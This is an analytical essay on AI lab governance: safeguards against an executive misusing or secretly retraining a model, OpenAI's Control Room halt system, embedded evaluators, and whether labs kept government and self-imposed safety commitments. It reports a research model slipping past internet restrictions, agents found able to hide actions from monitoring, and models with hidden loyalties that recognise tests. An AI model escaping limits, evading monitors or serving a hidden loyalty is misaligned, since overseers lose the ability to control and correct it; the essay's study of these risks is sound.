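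A log that executives can't erase could show directors what the chief executive had done with the model, though it wouldn't stop him from doing it. The system would copy every request and answer to storage that allows additions but no deletions, and a board committee or an outside firm would hold the keys. In Becker's condition, the log raises p, the chance of punishment, but only if somebody reads it and the chief executive can't run the model on machines that keep no log.

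A lab could publish rules on whom its model obeys and train the model to refuse requests that break them. The people who write the rules and train the model would control what it refuses, but the public could at least read the rules. A model that followed good rules would refuse both requests, whoever made them. The chief executive has avoided this by choosing a version that does not refuse. He might also get past an ordinary version by splitting the work into pieces that look harmless.

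Checks for hidden loyalties target his second request. Testers from outside the training team would trace who had changed the training data, study the new model's internal workings, and put it in staged situations where it could help the chief executive at someone else's expense. They would have a fair chance of catching crude tampering in the data. A hidden loyalty is much harder to detect in the finished model, because the testers don't know whose interests to look for or what might trigger the behaviour, and a capable model may recognise a test.

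An internal audit team would check whether these rules were working, for instance by comparing the log with the list of approvals. In banks, internal auditors usually report to a committee of the board, so the executives they examine can't simply remove them. Here the directors would have good reason to listen, since they are the targets. But an audit every three months would miss a ten-day plan, so the team would also need automatic alerts.

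A lab could also give a safety officer a veto over training runs, releases and the riskiest internal uses. The officer could block the tampered model after learning about it, but wouldn't normally see a private conversation between the chief executive and a model. The veto also offers little protection if the chief executive can immediately dismiss the officer for using it.

### Rules for models, and who can rewrite them

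The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids the model to help any person or group gain extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy, even if Anthropic itself asks. Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of Davidson and his colleagues. But the constitution covers only the company's mainline models for general access, so it might not apply to a special internal version like the one in the example.

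OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, was broader and vaguer in late 2025. It ruled out using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life. That would presumably cover rigging an election, but it is less clear whether it would cover a chief executive's fight with the board.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its in-house models in September 2026. The code takes priority over the policies of the business running the model, which take priority over the user's instructions, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026). Neither the business nor the user can switch off the code's bans on uses such as offensive hacking, harmful manipulation at scale and unlawful surveillance of civilians. The model must also accept attempts to interrupt, correct or shut it down. Microsoft had not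 yet trained any model on the draft. It planned to revise the text by the end of 2026, after six weeks of public consultation, and to use it from 2027, according to ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*.

The draft deals mainly with the danger that AI escapes human control. It helps less when the danger comes from one of the humans in control, because a model that never resists correction won't resist a chief executive who retrains it to obey him. A model that does resist correction is risky too, since its makers may be unable to fix its faults. Anthropic's compromise is that Claude may refuse to take part in something but shouldn't deceive or sabotage its overseers. This doesn't prevent the retraining, so people have to control who may do it.

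### OpenAI's reviews and its halt system

OpenAI has added checks on training since the summer. It divides a model's life into research, internal use and release, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), its Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions and the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation "may" oversee them. If management chooses which decisions these two bodies see, it keeps most of the power.

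OpenAI is also trying to adopt safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about an activity's risks that are used in aviation and nuclear power. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published in September, called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. Raj (2026) reported in *Stopped in 35 secs* that by November, OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. How much this requirement restrains anyone depends on who approves the safety cases.

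Stopping a job that has already started proved difficult. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the rules OpenAI set out in August. Software monitors the models as they work, adding an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the monitored activity. If the software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

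In September a research model reached an outside chatbot through a gap in its internet restrictions. The software detected this and a human reviewer acknowledged the alert, but the run continued. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and someone shut it down manually about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

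OpenAI's answer is Control Room, a central system it announced on November 9. Each research job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room that the job still has permission to continue. When a researcher or a monitoring system orders a halt, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. If Control Room breaks down, it blocks all requests until it works again. OpenAI also searches continually for models running outside the system, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has published no figures on how often anyone has used Control Room to halt a job.

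Control Room seems well suited to runaway agents because it doesn't depend on the job obeying an order to stop. It would do less to restrain the chief executive. His private conversation might not count as a research job, and his tampering with the training data could proceed if someone approved a misleading safety case. His own managers would also run Control Room and decide who may use it.

### How far has access for embedded evaluators gone?

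An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a lab with access like an employee's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic on September 12 to having embedded evaluators permanently, as the first step of a plan to slow the industry down. They would check that the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. He cited the example of bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's staff. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

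On October 15, Anthropic began giving six people from METR company laptops, desks and roughly the access its own risk assessment teams have, except to customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can demand redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR may dispute them publicly without revealing what was redacted. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over publication, so METR seems to have gained something by holding out.

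Other evaluators at Anthropic get less. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs approval to publish. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* lists the company's conditions for evaluators, which include holding no shares in it and not depending on it financially. But Anthropic chooses the evaluators, which gives those who want to be invited back a reason to soften their criticism.

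OpenAI's pilot with METR and Redwood Research was a small version of this. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, and OpenAI staff accompanied them on site. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the researchers found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

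On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, on terms well short of Altman's promise.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than METR had proposed |
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the staff it may talk to |
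| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, though he welcomes the agreements as a first step with credible partners. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

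Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) is harsher, objecting that OpenAI decides much of what the assessors may investigate. (The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.) That criticism is fair for most of the terms, but Apollo did win some useful ones. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

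These terms matter in the case of the secret request. Suppose an engineer notices odd training data and wants to tell someone outside management. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague, so the engineer could walk over to METR's desks. At OpenAI, an engineer who wasn't on the approved list could contact Apollo, but Apollo would have to bring OpenAI in before any substantive conversation. That could alert the chief executive, who may be the person the engineer wants to report.

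Apollo looks for models that work against their developers' intentions. This also leaves a gap, because a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be doing what one developer intended. Some of the same tests might still reveal that loyalty, but only if the assessors thought to ask whose intentions the model was serving.

### Which safeguards could management remove?

| Safeguard | Who would hold the power | Could management remove it alone? |
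|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | Staff with different bosses | Yes, if it is only a company policy |
| Permanent logs | A board committee or outside firm | It could stop new logging but not erase old entries |
| Published model rules | Those who write the rules and train the model | Yes, by retraining the model |
| Checks for hidden loyalties | Testers outside the training team | Yes, unless a contract or law guarantees them |
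| Internal audit | Auditors who report to the board | No, if only the board can dismiss them or cut their budget |
| Safety officer's veto | One named officer | No, on the same condition |
| Control Room | Researchers and monitoring systems at OpenAI | Yes |
| Embedded evaluators | Outside organisations | Probably, once their current agreements end |

At OpenAI, management can't abolish the Foundation's safety committee, but the committee can only act on what it learns. An audit team that answers to the board would be strongest at a company like Anthropic, where a trust elects most of the directors. It would add little at Meta or SpaceX, because the founder can remove the directors at will.

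An executive who planned to misuse a model would probably weaken its safeguards first, perhaps months ahead and for plausible reasons such as cost or speed. Labs could make this harder by requiring 30 days' notice to the board and the evaluators before any safeguard is changed, so that an attempt to remove one would serve as a warning. A company could write the notice period into its contracts with evaluators, so that breaking it had consequences. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, goes further and calls for legislation requiring embedded evaluators, which would mean that Anthropic could no longer remove METR's evaluators on its own.

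## Have companies kept the promises they made to governments?

Governments have mostly dealt with AI labs by asking them for promises, so a law requiring embedded evaluators would be a change. The White House collected a first set of promises in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments collected a second in 2024. Neither set includes a penalty for breaking the promises or makes anyone responsible for checking whether companies keep them.

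### The White House commitments of 2023

Seven companies signed in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The original White House fact sheet, which an archive of AI policy documents reproduces as AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), lists eight promises:

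- to test systems before release, partly with independent experts;
- to share information about risks with other companies, governments and researchers;
- to protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders;
- to help outsiders find and report flaws;
- to develop watermarks or other ways of marking AI-generated content;
- to report publicly on what systems can do, where they fall short and how people should use them;
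- to prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
- to build AI that helps with major problems such as cancer and climate change.

The July version covered only models more powerful than the industry's current best. A lab slightly behind its rivals could therefore keep releasing models the promises didn't cover. For the September signatories, the White House widened the scope to any model more powerful than the company's own best.

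A more serious gap is that the companies promised to test their models but not to act on the results. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (Ee and O'Brien, 2023) points out that the commitments don't specify how test results should affect a decision to release. A lab could discover that its new model helps people plan cyberattacks, release it anyway, and still have kept its promise to test.

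The Biden administration presented the promises as a temporary measure. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called them "an important bridge to government action", and the companies said they would keep the promises until regulations on the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but the promises still stand.

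### How 16 companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores all 16 signatories on 30 yes-or-no indicators based on the eight promises, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. It counts only what each company had itself published by the end of 2024.

Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of them. The whole team settled the rest and attributed many of the disagreements to the vague wording of the promises. If careful readers disagree on about a quarter of the items, a company accused of breaking a promise can usually find a reading under which it didn't.

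The average score was about 53% (figures in different versions of the abstract range from 52% to 54%). OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The companies did worst on the security of model weights, with an average of 17% and zeros for 11 of the 16. (The detailed results give 23% and ten zeros, because they award Palantir full marks where the abstract's figures give it none.)

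A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It doesn't prove that the company broke its promise, because only one of the eight promises was about publishing anything. Companies also have a good reason to keep quiet about security, since describing how a lab watches for spies could help them avoid detection. Wang and colleagues accept this but note that at least one company met each security indicator, so the others could probably disclose more without much harm.

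The scores can also overstate how well a company has kept its promises. Eight signatories make no audio or image models, yet they received full scores for marking AI-generated audio and images, which helped raise the average on that promise to 92%. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

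The study also couldn't measure how well a company did the work it described. In September 2026 The New York Times reported that OpenAI, the top scorer, had ignored staff concerns about model security months before its agents broke into Hugging Face (cited in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). That happened long after the study's cut-off, but a study done at the time would also have missed it if it had relied on what OpenAI chose to publish.

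### What the Seoul commitments added

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They included all seven companies in the White House's first group, as well as xAI, France's Mistral AI, China's Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates. Four more joined by February 2025.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" and explain what the company would do if a model reached them. The companies also promised that "in the extreme" they would "not [...] develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

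This went much further than the White House commitments. It set out what companies should do after a bad test result, and because it covered development, it could apply to a model that a lab never released.

But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether a model has reached them, with advice from governments "as appropriate". The companies may also change their approach if they publicly explain why. Suppose a lab's threshold is a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and a new model reaches it a week before launch. The lab could cancel the launch, decide that its safeguards are good enough, or redefine the threshold and publish its reasons. Outsiders might object, but the text gives them no authority to overrule the lab.

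The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt dangerous models but said it would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures" (UK government, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, 2024). According to Computer Weekly, the British government had said three months earlier that voluntary measures would probably be "incommensurate to the risk" from the most advanced systems.

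At the UK's Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let the British government test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

### Who published a safety framework on time?

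Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so they could meet this part of the promise by keeping them. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated list from around the deadline, shows that eleven of the 20 signatories had published a framework. The eleven were those three and Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and xAI, although xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia had also published one by March 2025.

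| Status by March 2025 | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (draft) |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
| Published nothing | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

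The missing companies were slow to catch up. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counted eight signatories that still had not honoured the commitment in November, apparently including IBM and Samsung. METR's list had the same twelve companies in December.

Some of the eight were not really competing to build the most capable models, which may be why they never published a safety framework, but they had still promised to. When the commitments were announced, Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman said he looked forward to "discussing our safety framework" at the French summit. Inflection appears never to have published one, and it faced no penalty.

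The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the published frameworks with the full text of the commitments and concluded that most of the original sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one component. This is a strict test, since a company fails by missing a single component. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) names Meta, xAI and Mistral among those that fell short.

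A bigger difficulty is that many frameworks are too vague to test. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed twelve of them against 65 criteria and found that the wording often made it hard to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. A company can therefore meet the deadline with a framework that commits it to very little.

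### Models released before their safety reports

Labs usually describe a new model's abilities and safety tests in a report called a model card or system card. In 2025, several labs released models before publishing their reports.

The best-known dispute concerns Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made it available to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a short model card about three weeks later. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had tested the model for safety beforehand. That August, 60 British members of parliament signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them.

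Google has a reasonable defence based on the wording of the commitments. The Seoul text calls for public transparency but doesn't require a report on every model, let alone by launch day. Companies also agreed to explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved in assessing risks, so a company could comply by saying that they aren't. The White House promise to report on models' abilities and limitations applies more directly, but it has no deadline either.

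The defence is weaker if the promises are judged by their purpose. Outsiders can object to a release in time only if they see the evidence beforehand. Calling a model experimental also does not reduce the risk once ordinary people can use it.

OpenAI also launched products without system cards. It released its research tool Deep Research in February 2025, about three weeks before publishing the system card, and released GPT-4.1 that April without one, saying it was not a frontier model. This is a better excuse than Google's, because the White House promises were meant only for models that advance the frontier. But OpenAI itself decided that GPT-4.1 was outside that category, and a lab under pressure to launch has an incentive to decide that its model is exempt.

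xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. The company had also missed its own May deadline for turning its draft safety framework into a final one. It had never signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the ones in Seoul.

These delays show that companies were willing to ask the public to trust unpublished results, sometimes for weeks, rather than postpone a launch. They don't show that any company skipped its tests.

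### Is the promise to stop still in force?

By 2026 the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model looked weaker. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached certain red lines. Its reviewers accused the companies of "moving goalposts".

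The index gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C each, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). These grades are a panel's opinions and cover much more than promises to governments. The institute also campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI. But the finding about pauses is based on changes to the companies' published policies, which anyone can check.

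The companies can argue that those changes didn't break the Seoul commitments, because one clause lets their approaches "evolve" as long as they give reasons. But that clause concerns how a company meets the commitments, and reading it as permission to abandon one is a stretch. The text also makes no exception for what competitors are doing. That is hard to reconcile with a policy like Google's, under which a rival's similar but poorly protected model can count as a reason to accept a risk.

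Still, no one has shown publicly that one of these labs released a model it believed was above its own Seoul threshold. The labs loosened the promise before it required them to do anything, which is easier to defend than openly breaking it, though the result could be much the same for anyone relying on the promise.

### Would companies have done these things anyway?

Even if a company kept every promise, that wouldn't show that the promises had changed what it did. OpenAI, for example, had outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House that it would use outside testers. Companies agree most readily to what they already do, and governments that want many signatories have a reason to accept such promises.

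The scores offer weak evidence of this. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the September group averaged 45%, although both had more than 15 months to act before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues suggest that the early signers' existing business practices fit the commitments better. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four of the companies launched five days after the July announcement, also scored much higher than non-members (74% against 41%). The forum may have helped its members comply, but they were also the companies already doing the most safety work.

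Measuring the effect of a promise requires a baseline. Suppose a company met 20 of the 30 indicators before it signed and five more by the end of 2024. The promise could explain at most those five, and some of them might be due to customers, lawsuits or new laws. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so their study can't separate these influences. They recommend that companies report what they did to fulfil each commitment and whether they would have done it otherwise.

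There is better evidence that the Seoul commitments had an effect. Only three companies had detailed frameworks beforehand, and nine more had published one by March 2025, several within days of the summit deadline. All twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list had signed the commitments. The EU's AI Act gave them another reason to prepare, since its rules for general-purpose models were due to apply from August 2025, but the summit deadline, unlike the Act, explains why so many frameworks appeared in the same fortnight.

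The Seoul promise probably caused some companies to write a framework, or at least to write one sooner. It is less clear whether the promise changed what they did with their models.

A promise can also be useful to people outside the company, even if it changes nothing at first. When British MPs objected to Gemini's late model card, they could cite Google's own commitment rather than just say that they disapproved.

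### Do companies keep the expensive promises?

The table lists some of the promises, roughly from least to most expensive. The costs are estimates, and the records come from different dates and groups of companies.

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Report what models can do | Almost none, since it doubles as advertising | All 16 companies by the end of 2024 |
| Publish a safety framework | Some staff time | 12 of 20 by December 2025 |
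| Publish safety evaluations | Possible embarrassment or a delayed launch | 5 of 16 by the end of 2024 |
| Share non-public information with the US government | Some loss of secrecy | 2 of 16 by the end of 2024 |
| Let the UK test models before release | Possible delays and changes to the model | Reportedly 1 of 4 by April 2024 |
| Stop a model whose risks remain too high | Potentially billions of dollars | Four leading labs had weakened their own pause pledges by July 2026 |

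This is roughly what Becker's condition predicts. If there is no penalty for breaking a promise, a company that cares only about money keeps it when doing so costs less than the damage to its reputation would. That damage is likely to be small if the promise is vague and few people check whether it was kept.

The promise to protect model weights doesn't fit the pattern, because it got the lowest score even though labs have strong commercial reasons to stop rivals from stealing their weights. The most likely explanation is that labs do more than they disclose. Secrecy may also partly explain the low scores on other promises, so the table is better evidence of what companies are willing to disclose than of what they do.

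Governments have continued to ask for similar promises. In late September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. They agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, accept independent assessments, and have an independent board committee review internal reports on the company's controls. Duball reports that the White House announced no means of enforcing these commitments, and that President Trump called the agreement "morally binding". LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that in December several of the same companies endorsed ten principles for responsible development that grew out of a meeting with King Charles.

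Independent assessments could be a substantial burden on companies if the assessors have real access and can publish what they find. But Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised, more than two weeks before the White House agreement, to admit embedded evaluators, so their compliance would be weak evidence that the agreement had an effect. Meta and xAI had made no such promise. If they let in assessors they can't control, the agreement is more likely to be the reason.

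## Have companies kept their own safety policies?

The labs have made their most detailed promises in documents they wrote for themselves. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar documents before the Seoul summit. Each company decides what its policy requires, whether it has complied and when to change it.

### How a safety framework works

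A safety framework is a set of if-then rules. The lab tests a new model for a dangerous ability, such as helping someone with a basic science degree to make a biological weapon, and compares the results with a threshold it set in advance. Work continues as normal unless the model reaches the threshold, in which case the lab must add safeguards, such as filters that block questions about pathogens and tighter security around the model's weights. A lab that can't get the safeguards ready is supposed to stop.

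One attraction of this approach is that people who disagree about when warning signs will come may still agree on how to respond to them. *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post from about a year after Anthropic's policy appeared, makes this point. For example, an engineer who thinks dangerous AI is decades away gives up little by promising to stop if it arrives next year.

METR promoted such policies early on. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) predicted that widespread adoption of good ones would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but that voluntary commitments would not contain the risk adequately.

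The hardest step is deciding whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't show that a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, so they don't establish that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory to find out, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

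### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 policy grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. Its central promise, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's progress outpaced its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described this as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

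Anthropic mostly kept to the procedures in its safety policy. In October 2024 it admitted a few lapses, according to the version history on its website (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk.

The policy also led Anthropic to develop better filters for dangerous requests, which it needed to meet the ASL-3 standard. The company switched on the full set of safeguards in May 2025. This is reasonable evidence that a voluntary rule can work when following it is not too great a burden.

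But the rule kept moving. Anthropic had revised the policy eight times by July 2026.

| Version | Main changes | Looser or stricter? |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Full tests every six months instead of three; a new threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Mixed |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | More thresholds, but no more promise to define each level's tests before building models at the level below | Mixed |
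| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No unilateral promise to pause; regular risk reports, some with outside review | Looser on stopping, stricter on reporting |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | A new definition of the AI research threshold; a reminder that Anthropic may still choose to pause | Mostly clarification |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stricter |
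| 3.3 (May 2026) | A revised threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons | Hard to tell |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A narrower AI research threshold; fewer employees see the unredacted risk report, but Anthropic must disclose when it redacts the public one | Mostly looser |

The timing of Anthropic's 2025 policy changes is awkward. The earlier policy required the company to define its ASL-4 tests by the time it built ASL-3 models. Anthropic dropped that commitment two months before it activated ASL-3 safeguards, and it narrowed the security standard in the same month it had to meet that standard.

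### Why Anthropic gave up the promise

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not reached the threshold in the company's safety policy for automating entry-level AI research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the entire policy.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what the whole industry should do. The demanding standards are on the industry list, and Anthropic writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

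Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite: ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, governments had moved slowly and now cared more about competitiveness, and a single company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards. The research institute RAND, for example, considers it "currently not possible" to secure a model against top-priority operations by the best state hackers.

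Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy and later joined Anthropic, wrote that the old rules had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as Gallagher quotes him in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. But he doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

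His worry is understandable. When a test result is unclear, even an honest evaluator might start looking for reasons to say "not yet" if a verdict of "dangerous" would cost the company a year of sales. Without the automatic pause, the honest answer is much easier to give, but it no longer forces the company to do anything.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is handling the risk well, in which case it must match them. Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one rival is careless. Anthropic considers that situation likely enough to prepare for, and a pause would probably be most valuable then.

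### Are those reasons good enough?

Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, the watchdog that compared companies' frameworks with the Seoul commitments, argues that Anthropic's retreat was predictable. In July 2024 the researchers Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht warned that companies' safety policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because investors and computing suppliers won't tolerate promises that reduce their returns.

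Other critics object less to the new policy than to how Anthropic had presented the old one. A commenter on Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls Anthropic employees describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. Karnofsky, by contrast, writes in the post that his hopes for the policy never depended on the commitments being ironclad. He wanted companies to try out practices that governments could later turn into a minimum standard.

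That is a sensible aim, but people may have taken jobs at Anthropic or defended it in public because they believed the stronger version. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider every lab's safety promises worthless.

The competitive argument also needs more support than Anthropic has given it. The company says that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Suppose three labs each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe this year. The chance that at least one does is about 5.9%, and it falls to about 4% if one lab stops and the others' risk stays the same. In this example, stopping raises the total risk only if it pushes the other two labs' risk above about 3% each.

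That could happen, for instance if the paused lab's best engineers and customers went to a careless rival. But this is an untested claim about how competitors would behave. Anthropic could also have kept a smaller promise, such as a 60-day pause, which would have been far less damaging to it than an open-ended one.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses to tying the company "to the mast". Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens once he heard them. A promise to pause is meant to work the same way, since a company makes it before it has a model that would tempt it to continue.

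Amodei defends Anthropic by saying it has made large sacrifices that no rule required. In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, cited the new policy among his reasons to doubt Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei replied with examples that included strict biology filters and a delay to the company's Mythos model. Those examples are evidence about Anthropic's present leaders, but an outsider can't infer from them what later leaders will do.

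### The first threshold reached under the new policy

The new policy faced its first serious test within nine months. One of its thresholds covers AI that speeds up AI research so much that progress could outpace human oversight. In February, Anthropic defined this as a model that could compress two years of progress into one year, and later clarified that it meant progress in AI abilities, not researchers' productivity.

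Suppose that in a normal year a lab triples its computing power and also uses it three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. To make two normal years of progress in one, the lab would need roughly an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling what each researcher gets done might fall well short of that.

On July 8, Anthropic narrowed the threshold again. Under the new version, steady or slowing overall progress does not meet the threshold, even if AI tools make that progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic reasoned that only an accelerating trend points to runaway improvement.

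An outside review soon made that change look significant. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that its models as of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by then. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) says METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the company had not quite crossed the threshold.

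On November 10, Anthropic told investors in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The amendment doesn't identify those models or give a forecast, so outsiders can't check the judgement.

This is some evidence for Karnofsky's view. Anthropic gave a positive answer once doing so no longer triggered a pause, and it relied on forecasts rather than waiting for proof. But it made the announcement in a legal filing, and Zinner found no separate statement in the company's newsroom. American law punishes companies that mislead investors in a prospectus, which may have done more than the safety policy to produce the disclosure.

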